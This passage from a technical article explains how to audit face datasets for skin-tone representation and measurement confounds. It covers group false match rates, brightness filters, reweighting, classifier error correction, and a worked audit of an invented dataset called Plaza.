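| Asian men | 0.0225 | 0.0143 | 0.0100 | 288 |
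| Asian women | 0.0533 | 0.0267 | 0.0160 | 277 |

Asian women's false match rate was 53 times that of White men on BFW and 16 times on BA-test. These ratios are safer to use than the rates themselves, because the paper gives the threshold for White men as 1 in 10,000, which doesn't match the printed 0.001.

Controlling the conditions explains only part of that improvement. The rate for Asian women had already halved, from 0.0533 to 0.0267, in the random sample, where conditions were uncontrolled. The controls then cut it by another 40%, but they cut the rate for Black women by only 4%. The rest of the difference between BFW and BA-test must have other causes, such as how their creators chose people and assigned them to groups. For example, a classifier that puts some people in the wrong group would lower the false match rate, because people from different groups tend to look less alike.

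### The cost in representation

BA-test has 3,631 White men and 188 Black women. By number of people, its entropy over the eight groups is 2.08 bits, compared with 3 bits for BFW, so its effective number of groups is 4.2 instead of 8. Wu and Bowyer don't give the group sizes before filtering, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance comes from VGGFace2 and how much from the filters. Either way, controlling conditions makes it harder to balance groups when the source is skewed, because every filter shrinks the smallest groups and equalising the groups afterwards means cutting all of them to the size of the smallest. Cutting each group in BA-test to 188 people would leave 1,504 people, 18% of its total.

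Wu and Bowyer reply that the number of people per group does not affect accuracy in one-to-one matching, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. They compared samples of 200 people with 15 images each, 100 with 20, and 50 with 25. In each of the eight groups, the three samples had nearly the same distribution of similarity scores. This is expected because a false match rate is a proportion, so testing more people only makes the estimate more precise.

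They accept that the numbers do matter for one-to-many search, where a program looks for a face in a gallery. If each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 2% in a search through 188 strangers and 30% in a search through 3,631.

The reply also doesn't settle whether the dataset represents people well. All the samples in its test came from the same pool, so the test cannot show which kinds of people the pool lacks. If the 188 Black women are mostly young actresses with medium skin tones, 50 of them will give about the same error rate as all 188, but neither rate will be a reliable estimate for older or darker-skinned women. BA-test passes a coverage threshold of 100 people per group, but with a representation rate of 0.05 it falls far short of equal shares.

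Wu and Bowyer equalised the groups for a smaller benchmark, with 90 people per group and five of each person's lower-quality images. All five recognition networks matched photographs of White men more reliably than those of Asian women, by 15 percentage points on average. The gap therefore remained with equal numbers of people and images and similar conditions, though factors such as hairstyle still varied.

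### Brightness filters that select on skin tone

The brightness of a face in an image depends on skin tone as well as lighting, so filtering images by face brightness selects partly on skin tone. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured skin brightness in 127,319 police-style portraits from MORPH, taken under similar indoor lighting. The average was 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women.

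The brightness of a pair of photographs affects face matching. With one of the two programs tested, the false match rate for Caucasian men was 2.7 times as high when both photographs were strongly over-exposed as when both were well exposed. Wu and colleagues found that a brightness band from 160 to 205 best separated same-person from different-person pairs overall, but it contained 62% of the images of Caucasian men and only 24% of those of African-American men. If a dataset with equal numbers of images from both groups were filtered to that band, 28% of the remaining images would be of African-American men.

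Wu and Bowyer used a wider band because the narrower one would have removed too many images. If brightness in each MORPH group follows a normal distribution, the wider band keeps about 73% of the images of African-American men and 66% of those of Caucasian men. It removes the darkest 24% of the images of African-American men and the brightest 34% of those of Caucasian men, so the range of skin tones narrows even though the group counts stay similar. The difference in average brightness between the two groups falls from 50 levels to about 25 but doesn't disappear, because groups within the same range can still have quite different averages.

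Equal lighting can mean using the same light for everyone or making every face equally bright in the image. Making faces equally bright may help recognition software, but it erases the differences that an audit of skin tone is supposed to measure. To measure representation, the lighting should be similar across groups, and the differences in skin tone should be preserved.

A filter can avoid mistaking dark skin for poor exposure by measuring exposure somewhere other than the skin. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested the white of the eye, using studio portraits of 17 darker-skinned and 57 lighter-skinned people with artificially changed exposure. Eye whites were about as useful as facial skin for identifying images that cause recognition errors. In under-exposed portraits of one light-skinned and one dark-skinned person, the distance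 between their brightness distributions was 0.05 for the eye whites and 10.15 for the skin. However, the portraits were frontal and 1,350 pixels wide. In a 112-pixel crop, the white of an eye covers a few dozen pixels at most, so the method probably won't work on most web images.

Filtering images by a general quality score can also remove some groups more than others. *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (2020) shows that raising a quality threshold shrinks the shares of Asian faces, Black faces and turned heads. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (Babnik and Štruc, 2022) tested eight quality measures on BFW and found that MagFace, which BA-test relies on, was most useful for reducing errors on White people. The evidence is mixed, however. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues,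 2025), only two of the measures in an international standard clearly varied with skin tone, average brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and bright pixels). Both gave darker skin lower scores. An auditor can check any filter by recording how many images it removes from each group.

### Matching photographs by brightness

*Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold et al., 2025) tested how much of an accuracy gap disappears when lighting is more similar across groups. The study used MORPH portraits of 2,798 Caucasian and 5,929 African-American women, leaving out men because beards complicate the measurement. One network isolated the facial skin, and another scored the similarity of each pair of photographs of the same woman.

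African-American women had higher scores, so a program was more likely to miss a match between two photographs of a Caucasian woman. The researchers measured the gap as d′, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. The gap was about 0.52 at the start. With a gap of that size, a random Caucasian pair scores higher than a random African-American pair roughly 36% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

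They tried three ways of choosing pairs:

- **Brightness difference.** They computed the median skin brightness of each photograph and the difference within each pair. They then matched every Caucasian pair to an African-American pair with the same difference, and kept those with the smallest differences.
- **Shape of the distribution.** They counted the peaks in each photograph's histogram of skin brightness and left out photographs with a single peak. Many of these were badly exposed. In 40% of the single-peaked photographs of Caucasian women, at least a quarter of the skin was almost pure white.
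- **Overlap of distributions.** They matched pairs whose brightness histograms overlapped most, again without single-peaked photographs.

| Selection | Pairs per group | Change in the gap | Change in average score, Caucasian / African-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest brightness differences | 10,000 | −24% | +3.7% / +2.0% |
| Smallest brightness differences | 1,000 | −47% | +4.2% / +1.4% |
| No single-peaked photographs | 5,000 | −40% | +3.5% / +1.2% |
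| No single peaks, at least one photograph with three or more | 3,000 | −58% | +4.7% / +1.3% |
| Most similar histograms | 1,000 | −31% | +5.9% / +3.7% |

Scores rose for both groups in every case, so the gap shrank without worse results for African-American women. This is good evidence that lighting contributes to the gap, but it doesn't show that lighting causes half of it. Two photographs with nearly identical brightness may also have been taken close together in time, and the experiments did not control for ageing between them.

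Matching pairs on brightness difference balances lighting only weakly, because two equally dark photographs count the same as two equally bright ones. The strictest selection kept 1,000 of 33,470 Caucasian pairs, about 3%. Each woman has 12 pairs on average, so the selected pairs could come from far fewer than 1,000 women. A fair comparison between groups may therefore rest on a small and unusual part of the dataset.

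### Filtering, matching, reweighting and collecting

When pose, lighting or image quality differs across groups, an auditor can filter the images, match them, reweight them or collect new ones. The opening example, with 80 frontal photographs out of 100 in group A and 40 in group B, shows how the first three methods differ.

Filtering applies one rule to every image, such as keeping only frontal photographs. In this example, that rule removes the false gap but leaves photographs of 80 people in group A and 40 in group B. Matching pairs photographs from the two groups that were taken under similar conditions and drops those without a match. Here it keeps 40 frontal and 20 turned photographs per group.

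Reweighting keeps every photograph but counts some more than others. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, describe it for comparisons of health care. The propensity score $e(x)$ is the chance that an item with conditions $x$ belongs to group A. In the example, it is 80/120 = 0.67 for frontal photographs and 20/80 = 0.25 for turned ones. Two common sets of weights are

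$$\text{inverse probability: } w_A = \frac{1}{e(x)}, \; w_B = \frac{1}{1-e(x)} \qquad \text{overlap: } w_A = 1-e(x), \; w_B = e(x).$$

If two thirds of the frontal photographs are in group A and one third are in group B, inverse probability weighting counts each one 1.5 times in group A and 3 times in group B. Weighting every pose this way gives both groups the pose mix of the whole dataset. Overlap weighting gives more weight to the conditions that both groups share.

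| Method | Photographs used (A / B) | Frontal share in each group | Error rate (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 80% / 40% | 3.6% / 6.8% |
| Frontal only | 80 / 40 | 100% | 2.0% / 2.0% |
| Matching | 60 / 60 | 67% | 4.7% / 4.7% |
| Inverse probability weights | 100 / 100 | 60% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| Overlap weights | 100 / 100 | 64% | 4.9% / 4.9% |

All four methods remove the false gap, but the error rates differ because each method applies to a different mix of photographs. When a real gap varies with pose, lighting or image quality, its estimated size also depends on the method. Li and Li estimated that White Americans spent more on health care than Asian Americans, by $2,167 a year with inverse probability weights and $1,227 with overlap weights. The first estimate was much less certain because few people had characteristics common to both groups.

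Weighting images changes the comparison between groups but not who is in the dataset, so the group shares should come from the unweighted counts. Weighting also fails when the groups share no conditions. If every photograph of group A comes from a studio and every photograph of group B from a surveillance camera, no analysis of the dataset can separate the effect of group from that of the camera.

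Matching images on named conditions doesn't control for anything nobody measured. Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021) therefore matched whole faces in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*. They encoded 30,000 celebrity portraits with an image generator, which gives similar pictures similar codes, and paired each woman with the man whose code was closest, keeping 1,000 images. The women and men then differed much less in age, race and smiling, but about as much in make-up, since few of the men wore any. Three recognition networks performed worse on women in the full dataset, and the gap was larger in the matched images, so the full dataset had understated it.

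That method is better for comparing women and men than for comparing skin tones. The generator's code also represents skin colour, so matching darker-skinned with lighter-skinned people would favour those who look most alike and drop the extremes of both groups. For skin tone, it is safer to match on head angles, blur, face size and background lighting, but not on skin brightness.

Choosing which conditions to hold constant is partly an ethical decision. Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2020), in *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020*, ran a face recognition contest that compared groups only within the same combinations of conditions, including head pose, glasses and face size. They called these conditions legitimate causes of differences in accuracy, but stressed that the list expressed ethical views and was open to criticism. Adjusting for glasses is easy to justify because people can take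 them off, but adjusting for exposure is harder to justify. If cameras regularly under-expose dark skin, adjusting for brightness removes a harm that people experience in practice from the result. An audit can report the accuracy gap with and without the adjustment.

Collecting new images is the only option that can make a small group larger while keeping conditions similar. The new images need the same range of poses, cameras and lighting as the rest, or they add a new confound, as probably happened in BUPT-Balancedface. Synthetic images are cheaper, but Huber, Luu and colleagues found in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* that face generators produce roughly the same mix of sex, ethnicity, age and head pose as their training data, so a generator trained on a skewed dataset would need steering to fill the gaps.

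## A worked audit of a face dataset

Plaza is an invented dataset of 10,000 web photographs, each of a different person. Of these people, 2,000 (20%) have darker skin, but an auditor who doesn't know this has to estimate the share. Ordinary cleaning steps cut it to 13.2%, and a skin tone classifier run on the cleaned photographs then puts it at 19.2%. This estimate is close to the original 20% only because the classifier's overestimate nearly cancels the drop caused by cleaning.

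### Target and labels

The auditor first writes down the target. Suppose Plaza's owner wants it to mirror a population in which 20% of people have darker skin, and to include at least 1,000 darker-skinned people so that tests can measure their error rates precisely. "Darker" here means steps 6 to 10 on the Monk scale, and shares based on other definitions are hard to compare with this one. Merler and colleagues listed the darker share of eight face datasets, from 5.4% for AgeDB to 46.4% for the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, but noted that the methods and the definition of "darker" varied.

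Next, raters judge skin tone on the photographs before any cropping, and each label stays with its photograph through every later step. Suppose three raters label each photograph and their median rating is always correct.

### Counting losses by group

Cleaning can remove most of a dataset. Merler and colleagues started with 100 million photographs and ended with about one million faces. They excluded turned faces, photographs without a face, black-and-white or blurry photographs, faces smaller than 50 × 50 pixels, and faces with the eyes less than 30 pixels apart.

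For Plaza, the auditor runs a face detector, drops faces turned far from the camera, and then drops faces that are too dark or too bright. The table shows what remains after each step.

| Step | Lighter faces kept | Darker faces kept | Lighter faces left | Darker faces left | Darker share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | – | – | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% |
| Detection | 98% | 92% | 7,840 | 1,840 | 19.0% |
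| Pose filter | 60% | 50% | 4,704 | 920 | 16.4% |
| Brightness filter | 90% | 70% | 4,234 | 644 | 13.2% |

Each step multiplies the ratio of darker to lighter faces by the ratio of the two retention rates. The ratio starts at 2,000/8,000 = 0.25 and ends at 0.25 × 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.78 = 0.152, so darker faces make up 0.152/1.152 = 13.2% of the remaining faces. Since the logarithms of these factors add up, the auditor can also attribute about half of the total shift to the brightness filter, 37% to the pose filter and 13% to the detector. Replacing the detector would therefore help much less than loosening the brightness filter.

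The cleaned set misses both targets. It has 644 darker-skinned people instead of 1,000, and its diversity loss against the 20% population share is 1 − 0.132/0.2 = 0.34.

Real filters also remove some groups more than others. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. The filter uses CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to keep the 30% of pairs that match best. Hong and colleagues inferred demographic groups from the text, images and source websites, then compared how often each group's data passed. Data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men failed more often. Some groups that were already rare in the unfiltered data also lost a larger share of their data. This pattern, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification, also appears in Plaza.

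Some cleaning rules depend on skin colour. To exclude unrealistic faces, *IndicFairFace* (2026), a balanced set of Indian faces, required each crop to have enough pixels within a range of skin colours. A range that is too narrow for dark skin, or for skin in dim light, would reject real people. Rules for group photographs can also exclude people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* audited 3,200 generated images and found a face in every one, but kept only the largest face in each. In real group photographs, this rule discards everyone standing further back, so it needs its own row in the table of losses.

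### Scoring both kinds of diversity

The auditor computes demographic entropy and a Vendi Score at every stage. The earlier worked example, which describes each face with three numbers, shows how the two scores can change. Skin tone is 0 or 1, pose and background each follow a normal distribution, and the similarity between two faces is $\exp(-d^2/2)$.

If the three factors are independent, the similarity is a product of one similarity per factor. The eigenvalues then multiply and their entropies add, so the Vendi Score of a large set is the product of one score per factor. For a normal factor with standard deviation $\sigma$, the eigenvalues are

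$$\lambda_k = (1-B)B^k, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1+u+\sqrt{u^2+2u}}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

A factor with a standard deviation of 3 has a score of 8.23, one with a standard deviation of 1 has a score of 2.93, and a constant factor has a score of 1. Two skin tones split 80/20 have a score of 1.43. Suppose pose and background both start with a standard deviation of 3. Cropping reduces the background's standard deviation to 1, masking reduces it to 0, and the pose filter reduces the pose's standard deviation to 1.

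| Stage | Darker share | Demographic entropy (bits) | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 20.0% | 0.72 | 96.6 |
| Detected, cropped and aligned | 19.0% | 0.70 | 34.1 |
| Background removed | 19.0% | 0.70 | 11.6 |
| After the pose filter | 16.4% | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| After the brightness filter | 13.2% | 0.56 | 3.9 |

The model leaves out face shape and clothing, and it assumes that poses vary equally in both groups. The Vendi Score falls mostly because the photographs now differ less in pose and background, as the auditor intended. But the entropy falls because the cleaning removed more darker-skinned people, which is a loss. Skin tone accounts for only 8% of the entropy used to compute the first Vendi Score and 20% for the last.

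A Vendi Score can't exceed the number of images, so the auditor should score samples of the same size at every stage. Sampling also saves time. Comparing every pair of images in Plaza takes a matrix of 100 million similarities, while a sample of 1,000 takes one million. Sourget and colleagues computed the Vendi Score on a sample to save time. For a text measure that also compares all pairs, they averaged the results from five samples of 10% each.

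Reporting demographic diversity alongside diversity in imaging conditions works only if each measure clearly belongs to one kind. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic, 2020) reports both for KANFace, a set of 41,036 images of 1,045 public figures. Simpson's index was 2.00 out of 2 for gender, 2.42 out of 8 for head pose and 3.24 out of 6 for the Individual Typology Angle. But the paper uses the angle to measure both skin tone and illumination, so the 3.24 doesn't show how varied the skin tones are.

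### Weighting by retention rate

Suppose the auditor has only the cleaned photographs and the retention rates. Over all three steps, Plaza kept 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 32.2% of darker faces and 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 52.9% of lighter ones. If $q$ is the darker share after cleaning and $r_D$ and $r_L$ are the two rates, the original share is

$$p = \frac{q/r_D}{q/r_D + (1-q)/r_L} = \frac{0.132/0.322}{0.132/0.322 + 0.868/0.529} = 20\%.$$

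Each remaining darker face gets a weight of 3.11 and each remaining lighter one a weight of 1.89. An auditor who labelled the original photographs already knows that 20% of the faces are darker, but the weights are still useful for other averages. For example, if a program fails on 6% of the remaining darker faces and 2% of the lighter ones, its error rate is 2.5% on the cleaned set and 2.8% after weighting to the original mix.

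Weighting can't recover the people who were removed. An error rate of 5% measured on 644 people has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for 2,000 people. The remaining faces may also not represent the missing ones well. Suppose half of Plaza's darker-skinned people are medium brown and half are very dark, and that the first two steps keep the same share of each. If the brightness filter keeps 95% of the medium brown faces and 45% of the very dark ones, it keeps 70% overall, as in the table. Weighting the whole group back up to 2,000 then gives the equivalent of 1,357 medium brown people and 643 very dark ones, although the dataset started with 1,000 of each. Weighting by narrower groups reduces this problem but requires more labels.

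Retention rates should come from the dataset itself whenever possible, because published miss rates, such as those from FHIBE, cover only detection and may not apply to photographs from other cameras.

### Correcting for classifier errors

Collecting three ratings for each of 10,000 photographs is expensive, so auditors often use a classifier instead. Its sensitivity is the chance that it labels a darker-skinned person as darker, and its specificity is the chance that it labels a lighter-skinned person as lighter. Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset have darker skin, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Of every 100 people, it correctly labels 8 of the 10 darker-skinned people as darker and wrongly labels 9 of the 90 lighter-skinned people as darker, so the measured share is 17%.

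If $m$ is the measured share, the correction used earlier for SkinToneNet gives the true share as

$$p = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.17 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8 + 0.9 - 1} = 10\%.$$

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the same correction on generated faces labelled by hand. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator. A classifier with about 97% average accuracy estimated the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.8%. A classifier with 86% accuracy estimated 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. A fairly poor classifier can therefore be good enough if its error rates are estimated accurately.

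Plaza needs both corrections, first for the classifier's errors and then for retention. With the same classifier, the cleaned set has a measured share of 0.132 × 0.8 + 0.868 × 0.1 = 19.2%. Correcting for the classifier's errors gives 13.2%, and weighting by retention then gives 20%. In the reverse order, weighting gives 28% and correcting for errors then gives 26%, because misclassified people get the wrong group's weight.

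*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order in a study of HIV among pregnant women. The researchers first weighted to account for the 19 of 244 participants who refused the test, then corrected for test errors. This works there because the weights depended on traits such as age and education, and the researchers assumed that test errors did not. In Plaza, however, retention depends on skin tone itself.

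#### Uncertainty

The corrected share is uncertain because the number of images is limited and because the error rates are themselves estimates. If $n$ is the number of classified images, and the error rates come from $n_D$ darker and $n_L$ lighter faces with known labels, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_D} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_L}\right],$$

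where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. The table applies this to 10,000 images with a true share of 10%.

| Source of the estimate | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|
| Classifier, error rates known exactly | 8.9% to 11.1% |
| Classifier, error rates from 100 darker and 100 lighter faces | 2.3% to 17.7% |
| Classifier, error rates from 100 darker and 900 lighter faces | 7.0% to 13.0% |
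| Raters' labels on 1,000 random images, no classifier | 8.1% to 11.9% |

When the darker group is small, specificity matters most, so extra labels should go to lighter faces. In the HIV study, specificity was measured on only 32 people, and the corrected estimate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

The last row is a reason to skip the classifier if the auditor can label 1,000 random images, because the raters' share alone is then more precise than the corrected one. The classifier is more useful when its error rates come from a large labelled set elsewhere, or when the auditor needs a label for every image.

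The formula can also give impossible results. With a specificity of 0.9, any measured share below 10% gives a negative estimate. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often, and that treating the error rates as exact is always wrong. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million studies in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* and found that the traditional 95% intervals contained the true value far too rarely. A Bayesian interval and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel performed as they should, so an audit should use one of these. The simple variance formula is still good enough for planning how many faces to label.

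#### Error rates from different lighting

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the audited photographs as on the labelled ones. Differences in lighting can easily make this assumption false. Suppose the auditor measures a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on well-lit portraits, then applies these rates to other sets in which 10% of people have darker skin.

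| Photographs | True sensitivity / specificity | Measured share | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit | 0.80 / 0.90 | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Dim | 0.90 / 0.80 | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| Over-exposed | 0.60 / 0.97 | 8.7% | −1.9% |

In dim light, more lighter-skinned people look darker-skinned, and the correction barely helps. In over-exposed photographs, the uncorrected share is nearly right, but the corrected share is negative, which is impossible. An auditor can tell from the negative share that the error rates don't fit those photographs, but the dim-light estimate of 24.3% looks plausible.

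It is safest to estimate the error rates from a random sample of the audited photographs. If lighting varies within the dataset, the auditor can group the photographs by the brightness of the background, not the face, and estimate the error rates separately for each group.

### Four tests for a confounded score

Several checks can show whether a visual diversity score is responding to pose, background or lighting instead of people. None is conclusive alone.

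An auditor should recompute the score after each preprocessing step. A fall in the score is weak evidence of distortion, since a uniform fill makes all images more alike. A change in the ranking of two datasets is better evidence. In the model above, an invented studio dataset with an even split of skin tones, one plain backdrop and a pose standard deviation of 1 has a Vendi Score of 4.8. Plaza scores 96.6 on whole photographs, 20 times as much, but 3.9 after cleaning. This reversal suggests that background and pose produced Plaza's lead.

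The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict pose, background and brightness from the feature vectors, and compares its accuracy with guessing. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test on 47 general-purpose networks. Using vectors from some of the networks trained to match images with text, a classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. In another test, 95% of each photograph was covered to hide its content, and the classifier had to identify the camera's maker out of nine. Its accuracy was over 20% for all the image-text networks and over 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

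Face recognition vectors hold similar information. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) used these vectors to predict how far a head was turned to within about 8 or 9 degrees, and whether an image came from a photograph or a video with 87% to 93% accuracy. But their random split put images of the same 500 people in both the training and test data, so the classifier could partly have relied on recognising people. An audit should put all images of a person in either the training or the test data, as Ramos and colleagues did with photographers. It should also predict brightness within one skin tone group at a time, because a network that encodes skin tone can use it to predict how bright a face is.

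If a classifier fails to predict an attribute from the vectors, the score may still depend on that attribute. Terhörst and colleagues caution that a classifier may be unable to learn a pattern that is there. They rated blur as hardly predictable, yet their classifier detected it in CelebA images with a balanced accuracy of 74% from FaceNet vectors and 68% from ArcFace vectors, compared with 50% for guessing.

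To measure how much pose, background and brightness affect the score, the auditor can reverse the regression, predicting the vectors from these factors and calculating the share of variance they explain. Successfully predicting a factor from the vectors does not show how much that factor affects the score. In the model of Plaza's whole photographs, pose and background each have a variance of 9 and skin tone has 0.16, so skin tone accounts for 0.9% of the total. If the nuisance factors explain many times more variance than skin tone does, that suggests a confound.

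An audit can also check whether photographs of the same person are much more alike than photographs of different people, as they should be. In the model, 10,000 photographs of one person under all of Plaza's conditions would score 68, compared with 97 for the 10,000 different people. When the two scores are this close, most of the measured diversity comes from the conditions.

The test needs many people, because networks handle some faces more consistently than others. Parde and colleagues compared frontal and profile images of 38 people, with each image represented by 320 numbers. For one person, 55% of the numbers differed significantly between the two views, but for George W. Bush only 2.5% did. KANFace has enough images for this test, about 39 per person, but it shows people at many ages, so some of the differences between images of the same person come from ageing. Comparing only images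 from one age could understate the differences, since those images may come from the same video and share its lighting and background.

**The auditor can swap in a set known to be uniform in skin tone.** Replacing Plaza's darker-skinned people with lighter-skinned ones photographed under the same conditions lowers the model's score from 97 to 68, so the score responds to skin tone. But a set with only one skin tone, and head poses that vary 1.5 times as widely as Plaza's, scores 101. If the score stays level or rises after a swap to a uniform set, that is strong evidence of a confound.

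Studio portraits are useful for the first kind of swap. The Face Research Lab London set, which Kabbani and colleagues used in their work on eye whites, has 102 people photographed in the same lighting, poses and expressions. An auditor can compare a group of 34 lighter-skinned people from the set with a group of 17 lighter-skinned and 17 darker-skinned people. The mixed group should score higher. Because the groups are small, the auditor should repeat the comparison with different random draws of lighter-skinned people. Su and colleagues repeated each of their tests of diversity measures with five random seeds.

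The portraits in Angélica Dass's art project Humanæ allow the reverse test because they show many skin tones under nearly constant conditions. *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity* (2018) describes a set of 3,353 of them. Dass matched each background to the sitter's skin tone, so the auditor has to remove the backgrounds before scoring the portraits. Otherwise, the variety of backgrounds alone could raise the score.

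### What to report

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets and found details of quality control for only 56.3% of them. For about three quarters, they found no discussion of the limitations of the methods used. They also recommend computing diversity scores with several kinds of feature vector.

The base of the logarithm also affects the entropy value. Georgopoulos and colleagues define entropy with natural logarithms but give 0.999 for gender, a value that two groups can reach only with base 2.

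An audit report should state the scale, the source of the labels, the losses by group at each step, and the scores before and after cleaning. Plaza's report would include the following.

| Item | Plaza |
|---|---|
| Target | Mirror a population with 20% darker-skinned people, and include at least 1,000 of them |
| Scale | Monk scale, with steps 6 to 10 counted as darker, plus the counts for all ten steps |
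| Label source | Three raters per photograph, working from whole photographs; their regions and how often they agreed |
| Darker faces left after each step | 2,000 → 1,840 → 920 → 644 |
| Lighter faces left after each step | 8,000 → 7,840 → 4,704 → 4,234 |
| Filter settings | Detector and minimum score, maximum head angle, brightness limits |
| Darker share | 20.0% before cleaning, 13.2% after |
| Demographic entropy (base 2) | 0.72 before, 0.56 after |
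| Vendi Score | 96.6 before, 3.9 after, with the feature vector, similarity function, fill colour and sample size |
| Classifier, if used | Measured share of 19.2% after cleaning, corrected to 13.2%, with the interval, the error rates and the photographs they came from |
| Tests for a confound | The result of each test, including any that failed |
| Targets met | Both before cleaning, neither after |
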